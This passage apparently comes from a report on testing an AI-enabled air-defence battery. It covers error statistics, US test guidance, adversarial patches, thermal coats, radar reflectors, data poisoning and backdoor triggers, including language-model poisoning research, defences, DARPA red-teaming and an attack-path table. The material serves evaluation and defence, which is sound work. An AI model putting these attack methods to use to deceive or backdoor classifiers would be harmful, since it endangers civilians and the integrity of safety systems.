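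The low-sun example shows how much the weights matter. A tenth of the harmless tracks had the sun in the lens, and they produced 80 of the 99 false alarms. That is an error rate of 8.1% in low sun and 0.21% otherwise:

0.10 × 8.1% + 0.90 × 0.21% ≈ 1.0%

Testers who worked only at midday would measure a false-alarm rate of 0.21% and predict 21 false alarms a month instead of 99. In a winter month with low sun on 30% of tracks, the same classifier would raise about 255. The airfield can record its traffic for a year to measure how often each condition occurs in peacetime, but it cannot record wartime traffic before a war starts.

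Correlated trials count for less than independent ones because they partly repeat each other. At 25 frames a second, a two-minute film of one helicopter contains 3,000 frames, but it mostly shows how the classifier handles that helicopter in that light. A common approximation for the effective number of trials is:

effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1)·ρ)

Here m is the number of frames from each flight, and ρ measures how alike the results within a flight are, from 0 for independent to 1 for identical. For 30 flights of 100 frames each and ρ = 0.5, the 3,000 frames are equivalent to about 59 independent trials. If the system makes no errors on them, the upper bound on its error rate is about 5%, rather than the 0.1% that 3,000 independent trials would give. Real datasets have the same weakness. One test set that Lenhard and colleagues used contains 70,214 frames from only 60 recordings.

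### Measured losses under new terrain, weather and sensors

Lenhard, Kels and Koch of the German Aerospace Center trained the same detector on different collections of thermal video and tested each version on all of them. CST, the largest collection, covers cities, mountains, jungle and water. Hamburg2 was filmed at a harbour and a university campus with two cameras, a FLIR and an InfraTec. LRDDv3 contains video of drones filmed from another drone, in false colour instead of grey.

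| Training data | Test data | Drones missed | Detections that were false |
|---|---|---|---|
| CST | CST | 54% | 3% |
| CST | Hamburg2, both cameras | 64% | 3% |
| CST | Hamburg2, InfraTec camera only | 93% | 10% |
| CST | LRDDv3 | 99.9% | 98% |
| Hamburg2 | Hamburg2, both cameras | 76% | 0.4% |
| Hamburg2 | CST | 89% | 14% |

Detectors did not always perform worse on datasets they were not trained on. The detector trained on CST missed fewer drones in Hamburg2 than the one trained on Hamburg2, perhaps because CST has more varied scenes. The Hamburg2 detector was also tested on new terrain, since its training frames came from the harbour and its test frames from the campus.

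The two Hamburg cameras filmed the same flights, so comparing them better isolates the effect of changing the sensor. The researchers scored detectors by average precision, which summarises precision and recall over all thresholds and has a maximum of 1. On InfraTec video, a detector trained on FLIR video scored 0.46, against 0.69 for one trained on InfraTec video. On FLIR video, the detector trained on InfraTec video scored 0.61, almost as high as the 0.63 for the one trained on FLIR video. Replacing the battery's camera could therefore have little effect on detection or seriously degrade it, so the testers would have to measure the effect.

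Within CST, the detector missed 12% of drones over water and 22% against the sky, but 64% in front of buildings and 68% in urban scenes. When a drone was close to the temperature of its surroundings, the miss rate rose from 38% to 65%. The detector also mistook aircraft for drones, the error that would endanger the air ambulance. These figures are for single frames at one threshold. A tracker that combines many frames might catch a drone that the detector misses in half of them, so the battery's miss rate could be much lower.

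Radar has similar problems. Synthetic aperture radar builds a picture of the ground from echoes collected along a flight path. MSTAR, the main test set for over 25 years, shows ten military vehicles in a single grass field, so a network trained on it might learn the grass as well as the vehicles. *ATRNet-STAR* (2025) introduced a larger set with 40 civilian vehicle types and five scenes, and reported that changes in viewing angle affected recognition more than changes in radar band or polarisation. Background clutter also remained a difficult problem.

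*How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (2026) describes an experiment that varied the viewing angles in the training data while keeping the amount of data fixed. Across 14 sets of training angles, accuracy depended on the gap between the test angle and the nearest training angle, not on the number of angles. Developers who can collect data from only a few angles should therefore spread them out, and testers should check accuracy in the widest gaps.

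### What US guidance asks of testers

Two US documents cover most of these problems. The February 2025 guidebook advises government teams that test a system during development. The December 2024 manual sets rules for operational tests, which check whether the finished system works for its real users in realistic conditions. It focuses on supervised learning, which the battery's classifier uses, and excludes reinforcement learning and generative AI. The *Policies and Guides Change Log* kept by DAU, the Pentagon's acquisition university, lists no replacement for the guidebook through April 2026.

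The Department of Defense's advice in its guidebook is to bring in testers before the design is settled. They can then ask whether enough relevant data exists and whether the requirements are testable. At the battery, a tester might notice missing pictures of air ambulances at dusk while there is still time and money to collect them. Testers also check the data itself, including whether the labels are correct and whether the pictures cover the whole mission.

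The operational manual requires testers to keep an independent test set that shares no examples with the developers' data. The developers must never see it, because they could otherwise tune a model to the test. The set must include unfamiliar conditions as well as familiar ones, and it should grow over time.

Covering the operating envelope is harder. Ten conditions with five settings each make nearly 10 million combinations, so testers normally try a well-chosen sample and interpolate between the results. This works for an aircraft, whose behaviour changes smoothly except where physics predicts otherwise, such as near the speed of sound. A learned model can fail at scattered points inside the envelope, and no theory predicts where. The Department of Defense warns that standard test designs therefore tend to make such systems look more predictable than they are.

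Its guidebook recommends measuring average and worst-case performance separately. For the worst case, testers use each result to choose the next input, searching for inputs that make the model fail. An enemy can search in the same way, though deliberate deception needs separate experiments. Finding 12 failures among 10,000 inputs chosen this way does not give an error rate, because the inputs are not a random sample of the airfield's traffic. The battery needs both this kind of work, which Dong and colleagues call debug testing, and assessment testing, which estimates reliability.

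### Simulation as evidence

Testers cannot repeat some dangerous scenarios a thousand times in live trials, such as flying an air ambulance through thick fog toward a live weapons battery, so some of the evidence has to come from simulation. The Department of Defense tells testers to combine live and simulated trials to explore failures safely, and to check how faithfully the simulation represents the system and its surroundings.

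Simulation can isolate one cause at a time. Lenhard, Weinmann and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Clear Skies*, used a game engine to re-render 15 simulated drone flights in different seasons and weather. The drone, camera and buildings were in the same positions in each version, so any change in performance came from the conditions. Across several detectors that had not trained on bad weather, snow raised the miss rate by an average of 15.8 percentage points and fog by 12.7. The share of false detections hardly changed, so an operator watching the alarms would have had little sign that the detectors were missing more targets.

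These results are for simulated snow and fog. The simulation left out droplets on the lens, and the researchers had to adjust the rain by hand to make it look plausible. They also note that real drone footage in bad weather is scarce, which makes the simulated losses hard to check. Indirect evidence suggests that the simulated images are useful. When Lenhard and colleagues added them to the training data, the miss rate fell by an average of 4.4 percentage points on one real dataset but stayed about the same on another.

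To validate a simulator for the battery, testers could fly 200 real drones, recreate every flight in the simulator, and compare the classifier's errors. If the classifier misses 4% of the drones in simulation and 12% outdoors, the simulator is too easy. Similar error rates in clear weather would not show that the simulator models fog accurately. A million simulated trials without an error would give an upper bound of 3 in a million on the error rate inside the simulator, but they would not make the simulator any more realistic.

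### Retesting after the model changes

Three thousand clean trials are evidence about the version tested, and a later version may fail differently. Suppose engineers retrain the classifier and its false alarm rate stays at 1%. It might no longer make 60 of its 99 old errors but make 60 new ones, some of them on air ambulances. The overall rate would not reveal this, so testers should run both versions on the same tracks and study every disagreement. The Department of Defense also says that for systems that keep learning, repeat tests must cover worst-case as well as average performance.

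Changes other than retraining can also require new tests. The Department of Defense lists new sensors and data feeds among the changes that call for another evaluation, and it tells testers to consider the effects of compressing a model to fit different hardware. Programme managers must set criteria that trigger testing after fielding, and testers must be able to detect when incoming data starts to drift. Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025) go further in *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* and argue that a system should count as assured only while this testing and monitoring continues. A changed model may also need a new legal review.

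Hidden test data also becomes less reliable with repeated use. Each time developers learn that a version failed and try again, they learn a little about the test, so after twenty attempts a pass may be partly due to luck. This is a good reason for the manual's rule that the independent test set should grow.

### Whether testing can suffice for rare, severe failures

An official may want to know that the battery will make fewer than one wrongful engagement in ten years. By the 3/n rule, that takes thirty years of operation without a wrongful engagement, or about 3.6 million harmless tracks. Ten similar airfields could collect that many in three years by running batteries with their launchers disconnected, but the results would count only if nobody updated the model during the trial and traffic at the ten sites was representative of traffic everywhere. The trial would also provide little evidence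 about how crews perform under attack.

Dong and colleagues are relatively optimistic about statistical evidence. They argue that nobody needs to prove that a classifier never errs, since every practical use has some acceptable level of risk. They estimate how often small variations of each test input change the label, so that one picture provides evidence about a small region of possible pictures. The method depends on knowing the operational profile. They tried it on simulated underwater vehicles and a real ground vehicle.

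The Department of Defense is more doubtful, and says in its guidebook that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components, partly because their errors often follow no predictable statistical distribution. This is a strong objection to interpolating between test points but a weaker one to counting failures, because the 3/n rule works for errors of any pattern as long as the trials are independent random samples of real use. Kapusta and colleagues warn that testers may need more data than anyone can feasibly collect, and this problem does affect counting.

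Engineers sometimes test safeguards separately to reduce the number of trials needed. If three safeguards must all fail before the battery attacks a helicopter, and each fails less than once in 100 trials, multiplying the rates puts the chance of all three failing below one in a million. Showing that each safeguard meets its limit takes only about 300 trials without a failure. But the multiplication is invalid if a common cause, such as low sun, can make the safeguards fail together. Ruling out rare joint failures by testing alone would take about as many trials as separate testing was meant to save.

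Testing can establish an error rate of around 1 in 1,000 under stated conditions, which is enough to reject a bad classifier and plan the operator's workload. It cannot realistically show that a frequently updated weapon will kill a civilian less than once every ten years. To show that, an official also needs other evidence, such as a readable launch rule.

### US capacity to test

All of this requires skilled testers, data and time. In *Weapon Systems Testing* (December 2025), the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, compared Pentagon test policies with practices at leading companies. These companies involve testers early, test in repeated cycles, use digital twins (virtual copies of a system) and keep collecting user feedback. The policies largely omitted these practices for the two acquisition routes that account for most weapons spending.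 GAO also found no evidence that the eight weapons programmes it examined had put the practices into effect.

GAO assessed policies because guidance is generally optional. The February 2025 guidebook recommends early involvement, but a programme can ignore it. Test officials told GAO that they struggle to match private-sector pay and depend on weapons programmes to fund new digital tools. GAO made 13 recommendations, and the department agreed with seven, partly agreed with five and rejected one. The audit covered weapons in general, so it does not show how well the department tests AI-enabled ones.

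Capacity for independent oversight has since shrunk. In May 2025, Hegseth ordered cuts at the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, which oversees the department's operational testing. Its authorised civilian posts fell from 126 to 30, according to a letter from Senator Warren's office (2026) citing GAO figures. The number of programmes it oversees fell from 265 to 173 in a year, after ranging between 237 and 266 since 2021, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). Some of the programmes dropped had finished testing or been cancelled, and the office decided that others no longer needed oversight.

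In GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (June 2026), the remaining staff said they had more programmes to cover, some outside their expertise. They thought this made troops more likely to receive weapons with undocumented shortfalls. Their view of the risk is informed, but GAO did not measure an increase in faulty weapons. Staff also worried that the armed services could use the middle tier, a faster acquisition route, to avoid some operational tests. GAO asked Congress to consider whether the law should explicitly require the office to oversee weapons bought that way.

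## Experiments that deceive or corrupt the learned model

Statistical tests measure how often the battery's classifier errs on ordinary traffic, but an enemy can also cause errors deliberately. An enemy who controls what the camera sees can search for a change that makes the classifier fail, and one with access to the training data can build a failure into the model. Researchers test how well such attacks work by carrying them out, mostly on civilian models and public data.

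### The attack as an optimisation problem

An adversarial input is an object, marking or signal designed to make a learned model err. Finding one is the reverse of training. Training holds the pictures fixed and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, while an attacker holds the weights fixed and adjusts the picture to increase it. Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *ARMOR*, write the attacker's problem as:

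max loss( f(x + δ), y ), over all δ in Δ

Here f is the model, x is the original picture, y is its correct label and δ is the change. Δ is the set of changes the attacker can make, such as those that alter no pixel by more than 1% of its brightness range or that fall inside a square on a car's roof. Without a limit, the problem would be trivial, because the attacker could replace the drone in the picture with a bird.

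A simplified classifier shows why tiny changes can matter. Suppose it multiplies each of 10,000 pixels by a weight of about 0.02, positive or negative, and adds up the results. The attacker changes every pixel by 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, upwards where the weight is positive and downwards where it is negative. Every change then pushes the score the same way:

10,000 × 0.02 × 0.01 = 2

If the changes went up and down at random, most would cancel out and the score would typically move by about 0.02, a hundred times less. Real networks are more complicated than a sum, but many behave enough like one over small changes to show the same effect. A classifier that copes well with dust and camera noise may still be easy to deceive on purpose.

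Researchers have known for more than a decade that learned models can be deceived. In an early physical example that DARPA (2019), the Pentagon's research agency, cites, alterations to a stop sign made a self-driving car's model read it as a 45 mph speed limit sign.

### From edited pictures to physical objects

A digital attack edits the picture file. Unless an enemy has broken into the battery's computers, the attack has to change the scene instead, usually with a patch, which is a printed or painted pattern that covers part of an object. Printers cannot reproduce every colour, cameras blur fine detail, and the distance, angle and light keep changing. Researchers allow for this by looking for a pattern that raises the average loss over many simulated views:

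max average over t of loss( f( t(x + δ) ), y ), over all δ in Δ

Each t is one combination of distance, angle, lighting and similar conditions. A pattern that has to work under all of them is weaker than one made for a single picture. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, tested both kinds on 24 simulated overhead pictures of vehicles. Patterns fitted to individual pictures succeeded on all 24, while a single printable pattern meant for every vehicle and view succeeded on 42%.

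An attacker's options also depend on how much they know about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights and can calculate the best direction for each change. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the model's outputs, or not even those. In a transfer attack, the attacker works out the changes on a similar model that they do have, hoping that both models share the same weakness.

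Decoys make something harmless look like a target to the classifier. Unlike an inflatable tank, which has to resemble a tank to a human observer, a decoy built against a learned model needs only the pattern that the model relies on, so an object that a person would dismiss might still score 0.95 for "drone". An enemy who put such a pattern on a civilian aircraft could draw fire onto it. Most published experiments try to hide a real target, so they provide little evidence about how easily an enemy could make a harmless object pass as one. A foam glider shaped like a drone needs no optimisation, and making the classifier more robust would not help, because the glider really does look like a drone.

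### Measured results on overhead, thermal and radar imagery

Cars seen from above are a common test case. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, attacked the YOLOv3 detector, as did Wang and colleagues. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images*, made coats with hidden insulating patches that appear as dark squares to thermal cameras. Lemeire, Law and colleagues (2025), in *SAIPAS*, simulated metal reflectors placed around military vehicles to mislead a radar classifier.

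| Study | Model and data | What the attacker knew | Type of test | Without the attack | With the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woo and Lee | YOLOv3, aerial pictures of cars | The whole model | Digital | Average precision 56% | 6% |
| Wang and colleagues | YOLOv3, adapted with 780 pictures of one street | The original model, but not the adapted one | Physical, printed patches on car roofs | Mean confidence 0.96 | 0.38 |
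| Shrestha and colleagues | RetinaNet, photographs of die-cast model vehicles | The whole model | Physical, printed decals | 21 of 21 vehicles detected | 21 of 21 |
| Zhu and colleagues | YOLOv9, thermal video of people | The whole model | Physical, coats | 7% missed indoors, 8% outdoors | 80% indoors, 77% outdoors |
| Lemeire and colleagues | AConvNet, MSTAR radar images | The whole model, but not the radar's viewing angle | Simulation | 99.6% accuracy | 69% of correct answers became wrong |

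Confidence here is the detector's score for the presence of a car, and the usual threshold for reporting one is 0.5.

Part of the effect comes from covering the object, whatever the pattern. When Woo and Lee put a random pattern on the roof, average precision still fell from 56% to 20%. The optimised pattern lowered it by only another 14 points. In Shrestha and colleagues' simulations, an ordinary decal of the same size accounted for between half and nine-tenths of the attack's raw success against detectors. A trial without such a control can greatly overstate how well an enemy's optimisation works, but it may not overstate the danger, since a random pattern can also hide a car.

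The arrangement mattered more in the thermal and radar experiments. Coats with randomly placed patches hid people in 27% of indoor pictures and 23% of outdoor ones, far below the figures for the optimised coats. Randomly placed reflectors fooled the radar classifier only 7% of the time, even when they covered every direction. Using eight reflectors instead of four raised the optimised attack's success rate from 69% to 82%. The radar rates count any wrong label, so mistaking one tank for another counts as much as mistaking a tank for a truck.

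The thermal attack does not seem to require knowledge of the model's internals. In *Thermal Topology Collapse*, Hu, Guo and colleagues (2026) used only detectors' outputs to design one reusable pattern of cold patches for pedestrians. They reported a 93% success rate in physical trials. Earlier thermal attacks mostly needed a new pattern for each person or pose.

Many counter-drone systems also listen for the radio link between a drone and its pilot, and some turn the signal into a picture for a neural network to classify. *Real-World Adversarial Attacks on RF-Based Drone Detectors* (2025) describes the first physical attack on such a network, with signals sent over the air instead of edited into recorded data. The battery has no radio detector, and if one were added, an enemy might be able to deceive it too.

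### Range, angle and weather

Sceptics object that attacks that work in a laboratory rarely work at real-world distances and angles or in real weather. Simulations by Shrestha and colleagues support this objection. The success of their pattern against a model that outlines vehicles in overhead pictures fell steeply as the camera moved away.

| Altitude, camera nearly overhead | Attack success |
|---|---|
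| 19–30 m | 69% |
| 30–40 m | 18% |
| 40–50 m | 7% |
| 50–63 m | 4% |

Camera angle had a similar effect. Averaged over all altitudes, the success rate was 29% when the camera was within 10 degrees of straight overhead and zero beyond 60 degrees. Resolution is probably the main reason. If each pixel covers 5.6 cm of ground, a decal 2 m wide spans only about 36 pixels, and the camera averages away any detail smaller than a pixel.

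Their physical test had no successes in 21 pairs of photographs. That puts the 95% upper bound on the success rate at 13%, so the test can't rule out the 12% they measured in simulation. The photographs covered only seven poses, and if the test counts as seven independent trials, the bound rises to about 35%. The one physical success came from another photograph, taken closer than the range they had simulated.

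Other physical trials suggest the opposite. In Wang and colleagues' trial, printed patches on real cars lowered the original detector's mean confidence from 0.83 to 0.01. Woo and Lee report that roof patches cut confidence to between 20% and 34% of its normal level from about 40 m up, on both moving and parked cars. At about 60 m, the figure ranged from 21% to 75%, depending on the car and the light. These trials are not fully independent, because both teams built on a 2022 experiment by Du and colleagues with the same side street and car park, and Woo and Lee credit their physical figures to that experiment.

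The physical trials also show that the most effective attack in digital tests may not be the most effective outdoors. In edited pictures, patches on the ground around a car reduced confidence more than a patch on its roof. Outdoors, the roof patch worked better, probably because it moves with the car and stays in view.

Evidence on weather comes mostly from simulation. Artificial rain, fog, snow and changes of light reduced Woo and Lee's detector to an average precision of 34% without any patch, and adding the roof patch reduced it to 7%, so the patch still worked in simulated bad weather. Woo and Lee also tried optimising patches with simulated weather, and concluded that this does not help the attacker because the patches reduced the detector's confidence less. But average precision fell further with those patches, to 4% instead of 6%, so whether the method helps depends on the measure.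 On thermal coats, the pattern fades above about 30°C because the patches are nearly as warm as the wearer.

Zhu and colleagues took their main measurements at 3, 5 and 7 m, distances relevant to a robot or a sentry camera but not to a weapon firing from kilometres away. Their 80% figure is also a share of individual pictures, and a tracker would probably detect some of the people missed in individual pictures.

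The objection seems right about detailed patterns on small, distant objects. Suppose a pixel of the battery's camera covers 2 cm at a distance of 2 km. The classifier labels the incoming drone at about 5.4 km, where a pixel covers 5.4 cm and a drone 60 cm wide spans 11 pixels, enough to show a few blocks of colour but little else. At 2 km the same drone spans 30 pixels, and a painted pattern could matter more. But the objection is a poor reason to skip testing, because an enemy can choose the day, the direction and the drone, so an attack that works only in clear weather from one side might be good enough.

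### Poisoned data and hidden triggers

Data poisoning is tampering with training data so that the finished model misbehaves. A crude attack mislabels many pictures, which lowers accuracy and may show up in ordinary tests. A hidden trigger, or backdoor, is harder to find because the model behaves normally until its input contains a particular mark, and then gives the answer the attacker chose.

Suppose the battery's training set has 50,000 pictures, and an enemy agent at a supplier planted 250 of them, which show drones with an unusual mark and are labelled "bird". The network can reduce its average loss by learning to recognise ordinary drones from their shape and to classify anything with the mark as a bird, since learning the mark does not increase its loss on the other 49,750 pictures. A drone with that mark could then fly past the battery.

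Statistical tests are nearly useless against this kind of hidden trigger. If the mark never appears in the test pictures, even three million clean trials will not reveal it, and an enemy would choose a mark that no tester is likely to try.

Language models could be exposed as well, for example if a command post used one to summarise reports about approaching aircraft. Researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions measured how many poisoned documents it takes to implant a trigger (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (weights) on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). About 250 poisoned documents were enough at every size. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker needs to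 control a certain percentage of the data, in which case the largest training set would have needed about 43 times as many poisoned documents as the smallest.

The same pattern held when the researchers poisoned fine-tuning, the later, smaller training that adapts a model to a task. Fine-tuning is probably the more relevant case for a weapon, because a developer is likely to adapt an existing model rather than train one from scratch. The main trigger made the models produce gibberish, which is much simpler than quietly misreporting one type of aircraft. It is unclear whether 250 documents would be enough to cause such misreporting, or whether the result extends to image classifiers.

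The main defence is to check provenance, which means recording where each picture came from, who labelled it and who has changed it since. Digital signatures can reveal later tampering, but they cannot show that the supplier's original label was honest. Inspecting a sample helps only if the poison is fairly common. If 250 of the 50,000 pictures are bad, the chance that a random sample of 500 contains none of them is:

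(1 − 0.005)⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 8%

If only 50 are bad, the chance rises to 61%. A second team could relabel every picture, but this would be expensive and would miss poisoned pictures whose labels look correct. If one supplier turns out to be compromised, good records let the developers remove everything it provided and retrain, instead of discarding the whole collection.

### Training against attacks

Adversarial training includes attacks in the training itself. For each picture, the program searches for a harmful change and then adjusts the weights to give the right answer anyway:

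min over w of the average of [ max over δ in Δ of loss( f(xᵢ + δ, w), yᵢ ) ]

If the inner search takes ten steps, each training step takes roughly eleven times as much computation. The model also learns to resist only the kinds of change in Δ, and it often gets worse at ordinary pictures. Wang and colleagues' review of earlier work mentions losses of up to 20% in clean accuracy, and one method for detectors that cut clean average precision by 36%. When they tried adversarial training on their own small dataset, it was unstable and gave poor results in every condition.

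Their alternative, ARMOR, replaces the search with two steps that take little computation. It blacks out the background in some training pictures so that the model has to learn from the car, and it pastes random patches onto the cars. Blacking out the background made the detector much harder to deceive but also caused many false detections, because the model began to treat any area that was not black as a car. A final round of training that included ordinary pictures removed most of the false detections.

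| Condition | Mean confidence, ordinary training | Mean confidence, ARMOR |
|---|---|---|
| No patch | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Digital patch, attacker unaware of the defence | 0.36 | 0.73 |
| Digital patch made against the defended model | 0.14 | 0.62 |
| Printed patch on a real car | 0.38 | 0.75 |
| Motion blur, no patch | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| Motion blur, printed patch | 0.23 | 0.59 |

This is a substantial improvement, but ARMOR does worse than the ordinary detector on blurred pictures when there is no attack. Its confidence fell to 0.65, while the ordinary detector's stayed at 0.95. ARMOR could therefore do more harm than good in a weapon that follows fast objects if attacks are rare. A determined attacker can also lower ARMOR's confidence further than the table shows. Wang and colleagues got it down to 0.48, just below the usual threshold, by varying how they optimised the patch. With the other defences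 they tried, including finding and masking patches and compressing the picture to destroy fine patterns, confidence was no higher than 0.30 against an attacker who had the underlying model.

### Combining sensors

A pattern that deceives a camera may not deceive a radar, so adding a second sensor can make an attack harder. How much harder depends on how the weapon combines the sensors' outputs. Suppose the battery had two independent classifiers, one for camera images and one for radar echoes, and each caught 95% of drones and raised false alarms on 1% of harmless objects.

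| Rule for raising an alarm | Drones caught | False alarms | Drones caught if the enemy defeats the camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both must say "drone" | 90.25% | 0.01% | 0% |
| Either may say "drone" | 99.75% | 1.99% | 95% |

Requiring both sensors to agree that an aircraft is hostile protects the air ambulance, but an enemy can then hide a drone by fooling either sensor. If a hostile reading from one sensor is enough, the airfield is protected, but false alarms double and an enemy can make something harmless look hostile by fooling only one sensor. The system can also send disagreements to the operator, which works only when the operator has time for them.

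Sensors may also fail together, so multiplying their error rates can be as misleading here as in the fault tree. Zhu and colleagues mention previously attacking an infrared and a visible-light detector at the same time. Pairing a camera with radar is probably better than pairing it with a second camera, although nobody has published a physical attack on radar recognition that would test this.

### Randomised smoothing and its certificate

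Most defences have evidence only against attacks that someone has tried. Randomised smoothing offers a mathematical guarantee instead. The system makes many copies of a picture, adds random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common label. If the noise on each pixel value has standard deviation σ, the label cannot change as long as the attacker's change is smaller than the certified radius:

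R = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) )

Here p_A is a lower bound on the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label, and p_B is an upper bound on the probability that it gets the runner-up label. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values. With σ = 0.25, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, the radius is 0.125 × (2.33 + 2.33), or about 0.58.

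The certified radius allows only a very small change. A colour picture 224 pixels square has about 150,000 values, so an attacker who altered them all equally could move each by only 0.0015 on a scale from 0 to 1. A patch 20 pixels square covers less than 1% of the picture and contains 1,200 values. If it changes each by 0.5, the size of the change is 0.5 × √1,200, or about 17. This is 30 times the certified radius, so the guarantee, though mathematically sound, does not cover the patch. Adding more noise would increase σ, but it would also make the picture harder to classify, which tends to lower p_A.

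The certificate also guarantees only that the label will stay the same, not that it is correct. If the classifier already labels a helicopter as a drone, that wrong label could be certified. The certificate does not cover rotation, a new viewing angle, fog or poisoned training data, except where these change the pixels by less than R.

The method is also slow. By the 3/n rule, about 300 noisy copies must all get the same label to show with 95% confidence that p_A is at least 0.99. At 25 frames a second, that is 7,500 classifications a second for one object. Wang and colleagues put the usual number at thousands per frame and call the method impractical for detection. When they tried it, even a random, unoptimised patch reduced mean confidence to 0.46.

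### GARD and SABER

DARPA has run two programmes on these problems. In 2019 it announced Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD) to develop defences against broad classes of attack, because existing defences protected models only against specific attacks defined in advance.

GARD's best-documented results are testing tools. According to DARPA (2021), Armory is a virtual testbed where researchers can run the same attacks on different defences and vary the scenario. It uses the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a software library of attacks and defences that began outside the programme. ExecutiveGov (2021) reported that researchers could also use APRICOT, a public dataset of physical patches in real scenes. DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024) describes the handover of GARD's defensive technology to the Pentagon's Chief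 Digital and AI Office.

Such tools would let the battery's testers repeat known attacks after every retraining, but passing these tests would not show that the classifier resists attacks outside the library. The handover is also not evidence that any fielded weapon became harder to deceive.

The second programme, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), moves from models to whole vehicles. DARPA's *Sharpening AI Warfighting Advantage on the Battlefield* (2025) acknowledges that researchers had mostly shown attacks in laboratories, with full control of the data and access to the model's inner workings. On its programme page, DARPA calls the operational risks "largely unknown" and proposes to build an AI red team, a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses, to serve as a model. The team will combine physical objects, attacks on the AI model,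 and conventional hacking. Nathaniel Bastian, the programme manager, told DARPA that researchers had not fully explored how an enemy could use these together.

The plan begins with four months of preparation, followed by a nine-month stage with four exercises and repeated tests on uncrewed ground vehicles, according to AFCEA, a US association for military communications and electronics. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) states that the agency will give the red team different amounts of information about the systems to measure how much the team's access matters. The team must also consider several sensors at once, because the ground vehicles carry colour cameras and laser scanners, and the drones carry colour and thermal cameras.

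This design addresses the main weaknesses of the published experiments, which mostly attack one model through one sensor and often give the attacker the model's weights. DARPA does not appear to have published any success rates from SABER. Until it does, an official deciding whether to field the battery would need a similar trial on the battery itself, with painted drones at real engagement distances and a plain-painted drone of the same type as a control.

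## Assessing hacking, signal spoofing and physical capture

An enemy can attack the equipment around the battery's classifier rather than the classifier itself, by breaking into the fire-control computer, sending the interceptor false signals, or stealing a launcher and taking it apart. Security assessors work out which attacks are feasible, how much harm each could do and what would stop it.

### A security assessment of the battery

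The team first lists the assets, meaning anything an enemy would want to steal, alter or disable. At the battery these include the no-fire sector, the classifier's weights, the operator's power to approve a launch and the interceptors. The team then lists the entry points through which data, parts or people get in. Radio and radar receivers take in outside data even when a weapon has no direct internet connection, and a USB stick can infect a computer that has no network connection. GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018) reports that several programme officials nonetheless said weapons were more secure than other systems because they rarely connect directly to the internet.

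Next the team identifies its adversaries. The Department of Defense sorts them by skill into four tiers, from "nascent" attackers with only public information to "advanced" ones who can study a weapon in detail and run long operations. It also sorts them by access into insiders, who are authorised users; near-siders, who can physically reach the system but aren't authorised to use it; and remote attackers, who have neither authorisation nor physical access.

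The adversary's goal also matters, because some adversaries might rather make the battery shoot down an airliner than make it miss a drone. In a letter to Hegseth, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned that an adversary might manipulate a hastily fielded weapon to harm civilians or allies, since the host country might then restrict US bases. The letter cites no case of this, but the motive is plausible.

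An attack path connects an entry point to an asset. The team rates each path by the harm it could do and by the access and skill it requires, then chooses controls.

| Attack path | What the enemy needs | Possible effect | Main control |
|---|---|---|---|
| An infected maintenance laptop deletes the no-fire sector | Access to a contractor's computer | An interceptor explodes over the civil approach | Fire control accepts only signed changes |
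| A tampered update replaces the classifier | Access to the developer's computers | The classifier ignores certain drones | Signed updates and independent retesting |
| A forged command redirects an interceptor | A transmitter and the link's secret key | The interceptor flies towards a town | Authentication |
| False satellite signals mislead an interceptor | A transmitter in range | The interceptor drifts off course | Independent navigation |
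| A drone broadcasts a civil aircraft's identity | A small transmitter | The drone gets through | Comparison with radar and the control tower |
| Thieves take a launcher | Time alone with it | The enemy copies its software or fires its interceptors | Guards, tamper protection and revocable keys |

Finally, an authorised red team tries the attack paths on a battery loaded with dummy interceptors. The test needs agreed limits and someone who can stop it. In one case GAO describes, testers had to stop for safety reasons after merely scanning a weapon's computers. The department's 2025 guidebook on cyber tests covers the same topics, with appendices on threats, entry points, supply chains and risks to the mission, according to slides from CSIAC (2025), a defence information centre.

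### Why an enemy has no failure rate

Suppose an intrusion attempt has a 1% chance of success. If an enemy can make 300 independent attempts without anyone noticing, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

1 − (1 − 0.01)³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

The 1% is therefore of little use for estimating the risk unless the team also knows how often the enemy will try. Once an attack works, it may keep working on every battery with the same software until someone fixes the flaw, whereas camera motors mostly wear out one at a time. A test official similarly told GAO that the time needed to break a password is a poor measure of security, because the difference between hours and days doesn't matter to an enemy with months to spend.

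An enemy also looks for the easiest path, so if five paths into the battery are hard and one is easy, making the hard ones harder barely reduces the risk. In safety analysis, by contrast, halving the failure rate of any common part usually helps.

The two kinds of analysis can still share a fault tree. The team assumes that the attack has succeeded, rather than inventing a probability for it, and asks what still prevents an unintended engagement. In the earlier tree, a wrongful approval required both a classifier error and an operator error. An intruder who controls the console can change both the label and the picture, so the cut set shrinks from two events to one. GAO describes a test in which the attackers took over the operators' terminals, watched their screens and could manipulate the system. A second screen with its own cable to the camera would give the battery's operator some protection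 against a compromised console.

System-theoretic process analysis extends to attacks just as easily. For each command in the control structure, analysts can ask who might forge, delay or block it. This gives officials a usable statement, such as "if someone compromises the console, only the second screen protects the air ambulance", instead of an annual probability that nobody can justify.

### What tests of US weapons have found

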